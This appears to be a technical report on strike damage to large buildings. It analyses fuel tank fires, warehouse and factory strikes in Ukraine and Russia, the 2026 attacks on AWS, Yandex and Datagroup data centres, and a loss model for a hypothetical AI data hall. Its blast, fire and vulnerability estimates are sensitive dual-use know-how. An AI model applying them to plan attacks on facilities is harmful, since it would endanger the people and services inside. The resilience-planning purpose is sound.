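On this estimate, the fire could endanger another tank up to about 24 metres away. The 15-metre figure is rough because the formula is inaccurate close to a wide fire, and wind can tilt the flames and carry dangerous heat further downwind.

The structural limits are conservative for a steel-frame hall. A thin steel sheet that receives 21 kilowatts per square metre on one side and cools freely on both levels off at roughly 300 °C, where cold-formed steel keeps most of its strength. If insulation stops the back from cooling, the sheet reaches about 450 °C. The hall's frame would probably survive an hour of this heating, but plastic pipes, cable covers and foam-cored panels might not.

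### Spacing, bunds and buried tanks

Spacing tanks apart protects them from each other without any moving parts, but it takes up land and requires longer fuel lines, which fragments can also cut. A solid wall between tanks can block radiant heat and fragments in less space, but it can also restrict the airflow that nearby generators need for their engines and radiators.

Bunds keep a leak away from drains and other equipment. British guidance commonly recommends that they hold 110 per cent of the largest tank's contents. In the example, walls 22 centimetres high would meet that guideline, but if the tank emptied into the bund, water from a single hose at 1,000 litres a minute would fill the remaining 2 centimetres in two minutes. With walls half a metre high, filling the remaining space would take half an hour. Higher walls make access harder, and rainwater collects behind them, so staff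 have to drain it and close the valve again. Joints and pipe openings need seals that withstand fire.

A smaller bund makes a fire smaller but longer-lasting. If the same 20,000 litres burned in a bund 5 metres square, the fire could endanger other tanks only within about 12 metres, but it would last over four hours and surround its own tank with flames. Sloping the floor so that spilt fuel runs to a separate basin moves the fire away from the tank but needs more land.

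Soil over a buried tank blocks radiant heat and stops many fragments. But corrosion and leaks are harder to find underground, and high groundwater can lift a nearly empty tank. Concrete vaults are easier to inspect, but leaked fuel and vapour collect inside, so they need ventilation and leak detectors. Insulated steel tanks that meet the American standard UL 2085, which includes a two-hour fire test, are an intermediate choice. They are heavier and more expensive than plain tanks.

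Fuel lines can have a fire-resistant covering and valves that close when heat melts a metal link. The valves stop a tank from feeding a fire through a broken pipe. If a valve closes by mistake, the generator stops, so the owner should give generators separate lines and test the valves regularly.

Dividing fuel among many tanks limits how much one fire can burn. Belly tanks already do this, but they put the fuel directly under a hot engine. A burning fuel pool of 36 square metres under one generator could endanger tanks up to about 14 metres away, and generators often stand closer together than that. Placing the generators in widely spaced groups would reduce the risk, but during a long power cut fuel trucks would have to reach every group along roads that debris or fire hoses may block.

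## Warehouses and factories hit in recent wars

Since 2022, missiles and drones have hit dozens of large warehouses, shops and factories in Ukraine and Russia. Many of these are steel-frame halls at least as large as a data hall. Most of the public evidence comes from press reports, official statements and satellite images, so it is much less precise than the Dugway tests, but it covers modern weapons and buildings, which the older tests and surveys do not.

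### Strikes in Ukraine

On 27 June 2022 a Russian missile hit a shopping mall in Kremenchuk, and a few minutes later a second one hit the factory behind it. Human Rights Watch (2022), whose researchers visited both sites, found damage consistent with warheads of nearly 1,000 kilograms. The Ukrainian air force identified the weapon as the Kh-22, a Soviet-era cruise missile. The first missile reduced the mall to rubble, and the fire covered 10,300 square metres (The Kyiv Independent, *Russian missile strike on Kremenchuk shopping mall kills at least 20*, 2022). Survivors described being trapped under concrete, so parts of the mall were heavier than a plain steel-frame hall. At the factory, the second missile left a crater about 16 metres wide and 5 metres deep, destroyed six buildings and badly damaged the roof and one wall of another.

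In October 2023, S-300 missiles hit a sorting depot of the courier company Nova Poshta in Korotych, near Kharkiv. The S-300 is an air-defence missile that Russia also fires at ground targets. Its warhead weighs roughly 130 to 180 kilograms, depending on the version. RBC-Ukraine's *Attack on Nova Poshta terminal near Kharkiv* (2023) reports a fire of only about 300 square metres but describes the depot as nearly completely destroyed. Ukrinform's *Police show consequences of Russian missile attack on Nova Poshta terminal* describes less severe damage, including a breached roof and damaged walls.

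On 25 May 2024, glide bombs, which are aircraft bombs fitted with wings and guidance, hit the Epicentr home-improvement store in Kharkiv. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, identified them as UMPB D-30SNs, which weigh about 250 kilograms each. According to Michigan Public (2024), the first shock wave shattered aisles stacked almost to the ceiling, and the next bomb set the store on fire. The fire spread to 13,500 square metres and took 16 hours to put out (Bondar, *In Photos*, 2024).

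Cruise missiles hit the Flex factory in Mukachevo, in the far west of Ukraine, on 21 August 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Missiles Strike US Electronics Plant in West Ukraine* (2025). The factory makes consumer products such as coffee machines, and Root Nation's *Missile Strike on Mukachevo* gives its floor area as 55,000 square metres. The resulting fire burned for three days and covered 7,000 square metres, about an eighth of the factory, according to Euromaidan Press' *Fire in Mukachevo extinguished for third day after Russian strike* (2025). Komersant Ukrainian's *Five months after the missile strike* reports that the strike destroyed the warehouse facilities and that the factory took five months to resume work.

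Russia also hit several medicine warehouses that year. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine's second-largest drug distributor, destroying office and warehouse* (2025) reports that ballistic missiles destroyed a 29,000-square-metre building in Kyiv. The damage came to as much as $100 million, roughly the value of the medicines inside. In December missiles and drones destroyed more than 43,000 square metres of the distributor BaDM's logistics complex in Dnipro. The Public's *Russians destroyed a pharmaceutical warehouse in Dnipro* values the lost stock at over 5 billion hryvnias. Neither account gives the share of the damage caused by fire.

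Several postal buildings suffered less damage in 2026. In June a Shahed drone destroyed part of a sorting hub in Kharkiv and started a 1,000-square-metre fire, according to Razomua.media's *Shahed hits Kharkiv Ukrposhta hub*. Drones hit a terminal in the Sumy region twice in one morning. They destroyed its roof and some equipment, and firefighters put out the fire. Crews quickly contained the fire at Nova Poshta's main terminal in Kyiv, which covers about 14,800 square metres. The company reported losing part of the building, some sorting equipment and some parcels, although UNN's *Innovative Nova Poshta terminal destroyed in Kyiv following Russian attack* calls the terminal "destroyed".

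### Strikes in Russia

In July 2026 Ukraine began a drone campaign against the warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The war on the warehouses* (2026) gives such warehouses an area of 100,000 to 270,000 square metres, two to six times that of one Abilene building. Most of the drone types have not been reported. Militarnyi's *Moscow Attacked by Sichen and FP-1 Drones* (2026) says that one type Ukraine was flying against Moscow that summer carries a 40-kilogram warhead and another carries a warhead of up to 113 kilograms.

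Warehouses at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and Kotovsk, in the Tambov region, were hit on 18 July, the first night of the campaign. The fire at Elektrostal burned for three or four days, and satellite images in RFE/RL's *Satellite Images Reveal Damage To Russia's Wildberries Warehouses* show the building almost completely burned out. At Kotovsk, seven people died, but crews quickly put out the fire and the warehouse partly reopened five days later.

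On 26 August drones attacked Kotovsk again. Air defences shot down most of them, but several reached the building, and this time it burned to the ground, according to Meduza's *Wildberries warehouse in Russia completely destroyed in Ukrainian drone attack* (2026). The complex covered 108,000 square metres, and the regional governor said more than 100,000 square metres were burning, according to Euromaidan Press' *A warehouse built to hold up to 54 million items burned down* (2026).

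A warehouse near Voronezh reopened half a day after a strike on 23 July. About 70,000 of its 152,900 square metres burned after another strike on 11 August, according to *Wildberries warehouse in Voronezh Region of Russian Federation following drone attack*. Two days later, a fire destroyed almost 30,000 square metres of a complex at Chishmy, in Bashkortostan.

Reports on Russian factories contain fewer measurements. *Ukraine hits four weapons factories in Tula* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that in July 2025 drones hit the compressor station of an aircraft plant in Lukhovitsy and partly collapsed one wall. Satellite images in *Satellite images reveal aftermath of Ukrainian missile strike on factory* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) show that a missile strike in June 2026 damaged at least two buildings at a semiconductor plant in Voronezh.

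In the table, an asterisk marks weapons that are, or may be, outside the 50 to 500 kilogram range. Where a report names only a class of weapon, the table gives the usual warhead mass for that class. "Direct" means that a weapon hit the building itself.

| Building and date | Floor area | Weapon and warhead mass | Hit | Structural damage | Burnt area | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall, Kremenchuk, June 2022 | Not reported | Kh-22, nearly 1,000 kg* | Direct | Reduced to rubble | 10,300 m² | None reported |
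| Machinery factory, Kremenchuk, June 2022 | Not reported | Kh-22, nearly 1,000 kg* | Direct | Six buildings destroyed, one badly damaged | None reported | Not reported |
| Postal depot, Korotych, October 2023 | Not reported | S-300, about 130–180 kg | Direct | From a breached roof to near-total loss, depending on the account | About 300 m² | Company planned to rebuild |
| Epicentr store, Kharkiv, May 2024 | Not reported | Glide bombs, about 250 kg each in all | Direct | Burned-out shell | 13,500 m² | Not reported |
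| Flex factory, Mukachevo, August 2025 | 55,000 m² | Cruise missiles, usually about 450 kg | Direct | Warehouse facilities destroyed | 7,000 m² | Five months |
| Medicine warehouse, Kyiv, October 2025 | 29,000 m² | Ballistic missiles, usually about 480 kg | Direct | All | Not reported | Not reported |
| Medicine warehouse, Dnipro, December 2025 | Over 43,000 m² | Missiles and drones, types not reported* | Direct | All | Not reported | Not reported |
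| Postal hub, Kharkiv, June 2026 | Not reported | Shahed, 50–90 kg | Direct | Part of the building | 1,000 m² | Not reported |
| Elektrostal warehouse, July 2026 | About 190,000 m² | Drones, type not reported* | Direct | Hidden by fire | Nearly all | Closed |
| Kotovsk warehouse, July 2026 | 108,000 m² | Drones, type not reported* | Direct | Nothing critical | Small | Five days, partly |
| Kotovsk warehouse, August 2026 | 108,000 m² | Drones, type not reported* | Direct | Hidden by fire | Over 100,000 m² | Destroyed |
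| Voronezh warehouse, July 2026 | 152,900 m² | Drones, type not reported* | Direct | Roof damage | No major fire | Half a day |
| Voronezh warehouse, August 2026 | 152,900 m² | Drones, type not reported* | Direct | Hidden by fire | About 70,000 m² | Not reported |
| Chishmy warehouse, August 2026 | 186,800 m² in two buildings | Drones, type not reported* | Direct | Impact marks outside the burnt part | Almost 30,000 m² | Not reported |
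| Aircraft plant, Lukhovitsy, July 2025 | Not reported | Liutyi drones, about 50–75 kg | Direct, on a compressor station | One wall partly collapsed | None reported | Not reported |
| Semiconductor plant, Voronezh, June 2026 | Not reported | Missile, type not reported* | Unclear | At least two buildings damaged | Not reported | Not reported |

Sources disagree about the size of the Elektrostal warehouse. The Ukrainian military gave 188,000 square metres, while bne IntelliNews' *Wildberries warehouse strikes leave sellers facing more than $1bn in losses* gives 250,000. OSW's *Ukrainian attacks on Russian logistics hubs. Day 1616 of the war* (2026) cites a combined 552,000 for Elektrostal, Kotovsk and two southern warehouses. Novaya Gazeta Europe puts the two southern warehouses together at about 250,000. Subtracting those and Kotovsk's 108,000 from the total leaves about 194,000 for Elektrostal,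 so the lower figure seems more likely.

### How investigators identify a weapon

Debris is usually the best evidence of which weapon was used, because engines, fins and electronics differ between types and often carry serial numbers. At Korotych, explosives experts collected pieces of S-300 missiles, according to Ukrinform's *S-300 fragments found at site of strike on Nova Poshta center*. A third bomb fell near the Epicentr store without exploding, and investigators hoped to trace the origin of its parts. Outside investigators cannot always be sure where debris was found. In Kremenchuk, Ukrainian authorities presented missile remnants that they said came from the mall, but Human Rights Watch did not independently verify the weapon.

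A crater gives a rough idea of a warhead's size. Its width, like blast distances, grows approximately with the cube root of the explosive mass, so doubling the explosive makes the crater only about a quarter wider. Differences in soil or in the depth of the explosion can easily change the width by as much.

Video contradicts a Russian defence official's statement that the Kremenchuk mall caught fire from munitions exploding in the factory. Security camera footage reviewed by Human Rights Watch shows the hit on the mall at 3:51 pm and the hit on the factory at 3:59. Camera clocks can be wrong, but one video of the second strike also shows smoke already rising from the mall, so the strike on the factory cannot have started the fire there. Human Rights Watch also searched the factory and found old metal parts and heavy machinery but no munitions.

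Analysts find where a video was filmed by matching the buildings, chimneys and roads in it with a satellite image. Kohanets's *Ukrainian Lyutiy Drones Strike Kupol Air-Defense Plant in Russia* shows that they located a July 2025 strike on the Kupol arms factory in Izhevsk this way.

Many reports name a weapon without any such evidence. In November 2025 Russia destroyed a second medicine warehouse belonging to the distributor Optima-Pharm, this one in Dnipro. Kohanets, in *Russian Drone Attack Wipes Out Another Ukrainian Medicine Warehouse*, attributes the attack to drones. *Russia deliberately bombs medicine warehouses across Ukraine*, a later article from the same outlet, UNITED24 Media, attributes it to a missile. The later article also gives the building's area as 29,000 square metres, the same figure RBC-Ukraine gave for the company's Kyiv warehouse, so one of the two outlets may have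 confused the warehouses.

### Measuring damage from above

Analysts measure a burnt area by comparing satellite images from before and after the strike and outlining the blackened or missing roof. The accuracy depends on how sharp the images are. Each pixel from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which RFE/RL used for two of the warehouses, covers a square 10 metres across. If the outline of a 70,000-square-metre fire is off by half a pixel all the way round, the measured area is wrong by about 8 per cent. Commercial images are much sharper, but cloud can hide the site from both.

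The timing of an estimate often makes a bigger difference. On the morning after the August strike near Voronezh, Komersant Ukrainian's *One of Wildberries’ major distribution centers near Voronezh has been attacked* gave the burning area as 36,000 square metres. The later satellite figure was nearly twice that. Early figures can also be too high, as with the Epicentr fire, which was first estimated at 15,000 square metres or more.

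A building's contents can be ruined even when its roof looks sound in a satellite image. A drone may leave only a small hole, and the image does not show fragments, soot or water inside. At Chishmy, impact marks on the unburnt part of the roof led analysts to warn that the damage inside might be larger than it looked, according to *One-fifth of Wildberries warehouse in Bashkortostan gutted by fire following Ukrainian strike*. An image taken from directly overhead would also easily miss a collapsed wall like the one at Lukhovitsy.

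A fire hides the damage from the explosion. It can bring down roof panels that the blast had left in place, and afterwards the whole area looks the same from above. Only engineers on the ground could tell which frames the explosion had bent, which is why few of these cases have a figure for structural damage.

### When fire does more damage than the explosion

In the large warehouse fires, fire almost certainly damaged a much larger area than blast did. The best evidence comes from the two warehouses, at Voronezh and Kotovsk, that drones hit in both July and August. In July, explosions without a large fire closed the Voronezh warehouse for half a day and the Kotovsk warehouse for five days. In August, fire destroyed nearly half of one and all of the other. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has published how many drones hit in July, where they hit or how large their warheads were.

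Fire can collapse a large warehouse without an explosion. In January 2024, a fire spread through 70,000 square metres of a Wildberries warehouse in St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Blaze Engulfs Russian Online Retailer’s Warehouse* (2024). AP's *A huge fire engulfs a warehouse in Russia* (2024) reports that 50,000 square metres collapsed, a loss similar to the one near Voronezh.

Blast calculations support this. If all 113 kilograms of the heavier drone's warhead were TNT, which overstates the charge, the incident overpressure in the open would drop to about 10 kPa within 65 metres. Light cladding is often only slightly damaged at that level. By comparison, a square building with Kotovsk's floor area would be about 330 metres on each side.

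The explosion can do most of the damage when the fire stays small. The fire at Korotych covered about 300 square metres, but even the milder account describes damage to both roof and walls. It is unclear whether the explosion or the fire did more damage to the Kremenchuk mall, because a warhead of nearly 1,000 kilograms could have wrecked much of the building before it burned.

Meduza's *Ukraine keeps striking Wildberries warehouses. Here’s the toll so far* (2026) lists nine strikes between 18 and 24 July, including those that did little harm, which gives a rough idea of how often a large fire follows a strike. Five led to a major or long fire, three did not, and the size of the fire at the ninth is unclear. One of the three, at Koledino near Moscow, did not interrupt work, and the drones may have missed the building.

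Larger fires did not always kill more people. According to the same list, the July strike on Kotovsk killed seven people, while the much larger fire at Elektrostal killed one.

Slow detection may have made the Elektrostal fire worse. In Meduza's *They pried the gates open with their hands* (2026), one worker said the alarm sounded only after a large cloud of smoke had formed, while according to another account it never sounded. It is unclear whether the explosion had damaged the alarm.

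### Stored goods and metal machinery

The Kremenchuk strikes are the closest thing to a direct comparison between a building full of combustible goods and one full of machinery. Two missiles, apparently of the same type, landed 450 metres apart within minutes. One hit a mall full of shop goods and plastics, which burned. The other hit a factory that held mainly large machines and metal parts, where Human Rights Watch reports a crater and wrecked buildings but no fire. The contents probably explain much of the difference, but the missile at the factory also dug deep into the ground, so more of its energy went into the soil.

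The strike on the Flex factory destroyed the warehouse facilities, and the fire burned one eighth of the floor area. This fits the idea that stored goods and packaging fuel a fire more than production lines do, although no published plan shows exactly where the fire burned.

Besides machinery, factories contain oil, paint, cables and packaging that can burn, and some have combustible roofs. The strike on the Kupol factory started several fires, and three of the five steel workshops in the Hiroshima survey burned out. Fires are probably smaller in factories than in full warehouses, but too few cases have been measured to say by how much.

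How soon a building reopens also depends on its contents. If a warehouse has a hole in its roof, workers can move the goods and resume operations, as they did at the Voronezh building within half a day. A factory has to repair or replace its machines and test them. After large fires, the delay may come mainly from deciding whether to rebuild. In September 2026 Russian officials and retailers were still making that decision for each damaged warehouse and had set themselves a deadline of the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Russia’s trade ministry says not all marketplace warehouses damaged in Ukrainian drone* (2026).

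### Biases in the reports

Huge fires get news coverage, while a drone that makes a hole in a roof may get none, so a list of famous strikes overstates how much damage a typical hit does. Meduza's list is more useful because it follows one company's buildings over one week and includes the minor hits. But it covers full warehouses with very large open floors, and a similar list for factories might look quite different.

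Owners have reasons to disclose little about damage. Wildberries said the goods near Voronezh were "largely unaffected", which is hard to reconcile with a fire that burned 70,000 square metres, unless that part of the building was nearly empty. The company had recently exempted itself from liability for stock lost to drone attacks, according to PBS's *Ukraine takes aim at Russia's economy and morale* (2026), so its sellers had a strong interest in knowing what had survived. Flex confirmed that its factory was damaged but did not say how large the damaged area was.

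Officials also play down damage. After drones hit Moscow in June 2026, the mayor reported "minor damage" to one building at the Sadovod market. Charter97's *Media* (2026) reports that satellite images showed a fifth of the market was gone. The attacking side has an incentive to overstate damage. Ukraine's defence ministry said that seven of Wildberries' ten largest centres were out of operation, and the company did not respond to AP's request for comment.

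Totals for the whole campaign are less reliable than figures for single buildings. OSW's total of 552,000 square metres includes the full floor area of every warehouse hit, even Kotovsk, which had little damage at the time. *In Voronezh, 70,000 sq. m of Wildberries warehouse burned out* cites a second figure of 444,000 square metres of unusable space. The difference is exactly the area of Kotovsk. The same article dates the 70,000-square-metre fire near Voronezh to the July strike, although other reports describe only minor damage that night. By August, estimates of how much of Wildberries' storage Ukraine had destroyed ranged from about 15 to 25 per cent.

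Reports sometimes identify the wrong building. Ukrainian channels reported a fire at the Wildberries warehouse in Koledino, but the company said the warehouse was working normally. The fire was in another firm's warehouse across the road, according to Nasha Niva's *Warehouse of 3PL logistics company on fire in Kolyadino, Moscow region* (2026).

Most of these buildings were also hit more than once. Missiles and drones struck BaDM's complex in Dnipro on the same night, and Ukrinform's *Russia destroys logistical complex of pharmaceutical distributor BaDM in Dnipro* does not separate their effects. Dividing the lost area by the number of weapons would give a misleading average, since one weapon may have started the fire that did nearly all the damage.

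## Data centers hit in 2026

The best evidence of how many servers stopped after a strike comes from operators whose data centers were hit in 2026, in the Gulf, Russia and Kyiv. Satellite images can show how much of a warehouse roof burned, but not which servers stopped. Amazon's case is the best documented because the company had to keep telling customers which services still worked.

### The first two days in the Gulf

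Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers with their own power supply, so a failure in one zone should leave the others running. The Bahrain region opened in 2019, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) region, which has three zones, opened in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

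At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, objects struck a data center in one of the UAE zones, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department cut off the site's power supply and its generators. Five hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on.

A second UAE zone lost power the next morning, about 17 hours after the first. Within minutes of that outage, AWS began investigating errors in one of its Bahrain zones. All three failures began on 1 March in US Pacific time, which AWS uses in its log.

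AWS at first described each failure as a "localized power issue". Nearly 36 hours after its first notice, it confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a third strike close to a facility in Bahrain had damaged equipment there. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. It did not name the type of drone or say how much of each building was damaged. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, according to Haranas. The Stack describes the attack as apparently the first on a data center belonging to one of the largest cloud companies.

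AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew as it learned more:

| Date of notice (local time) | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | No failure yet |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 3 March | "Prolonged" | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in the first zone to fail cannot be restored; work continues on the other two | Data held only in this region cannot be restored; next update in early 2027 |

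The first estimates covered a power cut, and AWS made them before it had permission to restore the power. An insurer or customer who relied on them would have badly underestimated the loss. AWS's public log had no further entry for either region by mid-November.

### Nineteen racks and an inch of water

Business Insider reported that one site initially lost 14 racks of EC2 servers, which AWS rents to customers, and five other racks. Water stood more than an inch (25 millimetres) deep. The 19 racks would be 0.5 per cent of the 3,800 planned for Yandex's Kaluga campus.

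One fire hose delivering 1,000 litres a minute would cover a 1,000-square-metre floor with 25 millimetres (about an inch) of water in 25 minutes. Water at that depth may reach only the lowest equipment in a rack, but it can also soak power connectors and cables near the floor.

An early count of lost racks may leave out machines that corroded later. Nobody can test a server safely until its power supply is dry. The count also excludes racks that were intact but had no power or cooling.

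### Why the outage lasted

When the fire department cut the power, the whole facility stopped at once, including servers that the explosion and fire had not reached. On 2 March AWS said that both regions needed repairs to buildings, cooling and power systems, along with safety checks and coordination with the authorities. AWS has not said which equipment it needed, but if it had to replace major cooling equipment, delivery alone could account for much of the delay. It announced the permanent losses 28 weeks after the first strike, which is within the usual delivery time for new chillers.

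The number of failed zones also made a large difference. While only the first UAE zone was down, AWS's main storage service, Amazon S3, kept working normally. According to AWS, customers who ran their applications across several zones were not affected. However, the surviving zones had trouble assigning network addresses for about 13 hours and could be slow to provide new servers. When the second zone failed, storage errors rose sharply, the website for managing customers' systems was disrupted, and customers could no longer start new servers anywhere in the region, even though the third zone was still running.

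One working zone may not be enough to recover stored files. Suppose a simplified storage system turns each file into nine pieces, any six of which can rebuild it, and puts three pieces in each of three zones. The file can be rebuilt if one zone fails, because six pieces remain, but not if two fail, even if the last three pieces are undamaged. AWS may divide its data differently, but it confirms that the service was designed to survive the loss of one zone.

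A system that could survive losing any two of its three zones would need at least three times the storage space of the original files, because each zone would have to hold enough data to rebuild every file on its own. The nine-piece system needs one and a half times the space of the original files.

Databases can fail in a similar way. Many keep three copies of each record and accept a change only when two copies confirm it, which prevents copies that lose contact with each other from holding conflicting data. With two zones down, the remaining copy may be complete and still unable to accept changes, because no second copy can confirm them.

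Software changes restored part of the service before any building was repaired. By 3 March, customers in the UAE could again store and retrieve new files, but many older files remained unavailable because part of their data was on equipment that was still off. AWS had also restored the management website, but its main database service, DynamoDB, had not meaningfully improved.

The data permanently lost in the UAE was held only in the first zone to fail. Cloud customers often keep a server's disk in a single zone and rely on backups elsewhere. Customers who had no backup outside the failed zone lost the data they kept there.

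AWS said it was "unable to restore access" to this data, but some of the drives may have survived. Fire, water, corrosion or an unsafe building could have prevented recovery, and AWS has not said which did. The second zone also took a direct hit, but in September AWS was still trying to recover the data there. The fire in the first zone may explain the difference, although AWS has not said whether the second facility burned too.

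It is also unclear why the third UAE zone was affected. AWS described it as operating normally on 3 March but listed it among the affected zones in September. The cause could be later damage or a failure in a system it shared with the other two zones. By 30 April the region as a whole could no longer run customers' applications reliably, although some still worked.

### Later damage in Bahrain

Fortune (2026) reports that the first drone in Bahrain landed near the AWS facility. The drone put one zone out of action. Within hours AWS had restored the functions that let customers start and connect servers in the other zones, but the whole region was later lost.

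On 23 March, Amazon said that nearby drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again (Bensinger, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). The company did not confirm whether its buildings had been directly damaged (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026). A nearby explosion could disrupt a site by cutting its grid supply or network cables, or by forcing staff to leave, so the disruption is weak evidence about the strength of the buildings.

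On 2 April, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) relayed a Financial Times account, based on one unnamed person, that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. The interior ministry had earlier reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the region offline. The date fits the reported strike, but AWS has not publicly linked the failure to it. In September AWS said that the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

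At least two zones in Bahrain failed, about a month apart, and there may have been several attacks, so the lasting outage there cannot be treated as the effect of one near miss. The UAE facilities took the direct hits, but AWS still hoped to recover the data in two zones there. Bahrain lost more data, but this does not show that a near miss is worse than a direct hit.

In the month between the two Bahrain failures, AWS urged customers to copy their data to other regions, and most did. After the second failure, MongoDB, a database company that ran services on AWS, told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their Bahrain systems could not be changed, moved or backed up, and that data held only there had no recovery option. Elastic, a search-software company, still listed its customers' systems there as inaccessible on 21 September in its notice *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain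 (me-south-1)* (2026).

How long customers were offline depended more on their backups than on the buildings. Amazon said many were already running their applications from other regions while Bahrain was still disrupted. Customers with a recent copy abroad could resume service long before the data center did, but those with no copy might never recover their data, even if their servers had not been near the explosion.

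### Yandex's data centers in Russia

Ukraine attacked Yandex data centers at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir between 8 and 11 October 2026. These attacks are more relevant to this report's main subject than the Gulf strikes because Kaluga was planned as a campus of large data halls, but less public information is available about the computers inside.

Satellite images indicate damage to about a third of the building at Sasovo. The share of servers disabled may be smaller if that third held offices, cooling equipment or empty space, or larger if soot or a power failure stopped servers under the intact part of the roof.

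The evidence from Kaluga, by contrast, concerns loss of function. Yandex said that the attack had disabled several modules. That would be most of the site if each of the four planned data halls counts as one module, but the loss could be much smaller if a module is a unit within a hall. Yandex has a commercial reason to present the damage as limited, but its admission that modules had stopped is more credible than a general assurance would be.

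Specialists think soot entered the server rooms through the direct free cooling system. This is a plausible inference, but power cuts, water, fragments, or overheating after staff closed the air intakes could also have stopped the modules.

An inspection could distinguish between these explanations. Heavy soot on the filters and circuit boards of a hall with an intact roof would support the specialists' view. Temperature and power records would show whether the servers shut down before much smoke came in. If soot was the main cause, workers would have to clean or replace the servers, as well as repair the roof, before the site could restart.

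At Vladimir, neither the damage to the building nor the loss of computing capacity is clear, so that attack adds little to the comparison.

### Kyiv: backups and a ballistic missile

Russian strikes also hit data centers in Kyiv in September and October 2026. One belonged to Datagroup, a Ukrainian telecommunications company. A first strike damaged the data center, but its services kept running from backups. On 19 October, a ballistic missile destroyed the site.

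The first strike damaged the building's structure but caused little disruption for customers. The Sasovo and Gulf cases suggest that a building with little structural damage can still suffer a serious loss of function, or at least that a lightly damaged roof does not rule this out. Backups protected Datagroup's services because they did not depend on the damaged equipment. Whether they could also cover the second strike would depend on where they were and how much of the normal load they could carry.

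The destruction on 19 October does not show that a ballistic missile would destroy a large data hall. The building had already been damaged, and its size and construction are unclear. A missile that wrecks a small building might destroy only part of a hall 300 metres long.

Some of the Kyiv sites were in office buildings, which usually have several concrete floors and many small rooms. These hold in the hot gas for longer than an open steel-frame hall does, but shield servers better from fragments. A data center in an office building may also lose power or access because of damage to another tenant's floor. These cases provide useful evidence about backups but little about cladding, purlins or portal frames.

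The construction of the Gulf buildings is also uncertain, because AWS's statements do not describe their frames, roofs or number of storeys. The 19 lost racks are therefore not a reliable basis for predicting the damage in a hall at Abilene.

### Structural and functional loss compared

In the table, "unclear" means the available accounts do not settle the point. "Functional loss" means lost computing at the site itself, unless the entry mentions backups.

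| Site and date | Building type | Weapon | Hit or near miss | Structural loss | Functional loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, first UAE zone, 1 March | Unclear | Drone, type unclear | Direct hit | Damage of unclear extent, with a fire | Whole zone | Data held only there cannot be restored |
| AWS, second UAE zone, 2 March | Unclear | Drone, type unclear | Direct hit | Damage of unclear extent | Whole zone; services across the region disrupted | Still under way in September |
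| AWS, first Bahrain zone, 2 March | Unclear | Drone, type unclear | Near miss | Damage of unclear extent | Whole zone | Not restored before the region failed |
| AWS, second Bahrain zone, April | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Damage of unclear extent | Whole region | Data held only in the region cannot be restored |
| Yandex, Sasovo, October | Large data center, frame unclear | Drones, type unclear | Apparently direct | About a third of the building | Unclear | Unclear |
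| Yandex, Kaluga, October | Planned as four data halls and a central building | FP-1 drones, according to their maker | Apparently direct | Unclear | Several modules | Unclear |
| Yandex, Vladimir, October | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Datagroup, Kyiv, first strike | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Damaged | Services continued from backups | Unclear |
| Datagroup, Kyiv, 19 October | Unclear | Ballistic missile | Direct hit | Destroyed | All computing at the site | Site destroyed |

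## Estimating damage to a large AI data hall

None of the operators attacked in 2026 has published both a floor plan and a full count of lost racks, so nobody can derive a loss figure for a large AI hall from the recorded strikes alone. An owner or insurer can instead estimate the loss from stated assumptions and compare it with damage recorded elsewhere. The estimate is for planning insurance, spares and fire walls, and does not predict what a particular weapon would do.

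### The hall and the damaged area

This estimate assumes that one weapon hits an unspecified point in a hypothetical hall 300 metres long, 100 metres wide and 12 metres high. At the power density of an Abilene building, the hall would support about 67 megawatts, enough for 480 racks of 140 kilowatts each. Two fire walls divide it into three compartments, each with 10,000 square metres of floor and two blocks of 80 racks. Each block has its own power and cooling equipment, but some pipes and cables run through other compartments.

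Serious structural damage means that the frame or roof needs replacing. Its radius, r, is an input to the estimate, because it depends on the weapon, the frame and where the explosion happens. The share of the floor inside the circle is

share = π × r² / 30,000

A radius of 15 metres covers about 710 square metres, or 2.4 per cent of the floor. A radius of 30 metres covers about 2,830 square metres, or 9.4 per cent. Both percentages are slightly high for an average hit, because part of the circle falls outside the building when the explosion is near an outer wall. Averaged over all positions in the hall, they are 2.2 and 7.9 per cent.

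### Why containment can matter more than the radius

If a fire starts and burns the whole compartment, the loss rises to 33 per cent of the floor, whether the explosion wrecked 2.4 or 9.4 per cent of it. Without fire walls, the fire could destroy the whole hall.

If f is the chance that a hit leads to a fire nobody can stop early, the average loss is

average loss = (1 − f) × b + f × c

where b is the share that the explosion damages and c is the share that the fire can reach. With f at 25 per cent, which is only an example, the results are:

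| Design | Average share of the floor lost |
|---|---|
| Open hall, 30-metre radius | 32% |
| Open hall, radius reduced to 15 metres | 27% |
| Three compartments, 30-metre radius | 15% |

For this hall, adding the two fire walls saves more floor than halving the radius whenever f is above about 10 per cent. Nobody has measured f for data halls. Of the eight Wildberries warehouse strikes in July with a clear outcome, five led to a major or long fire. A data hall has less to burn, so f should be lower, but it would have to be below about 10 per cent for halving the radius to save more floor.

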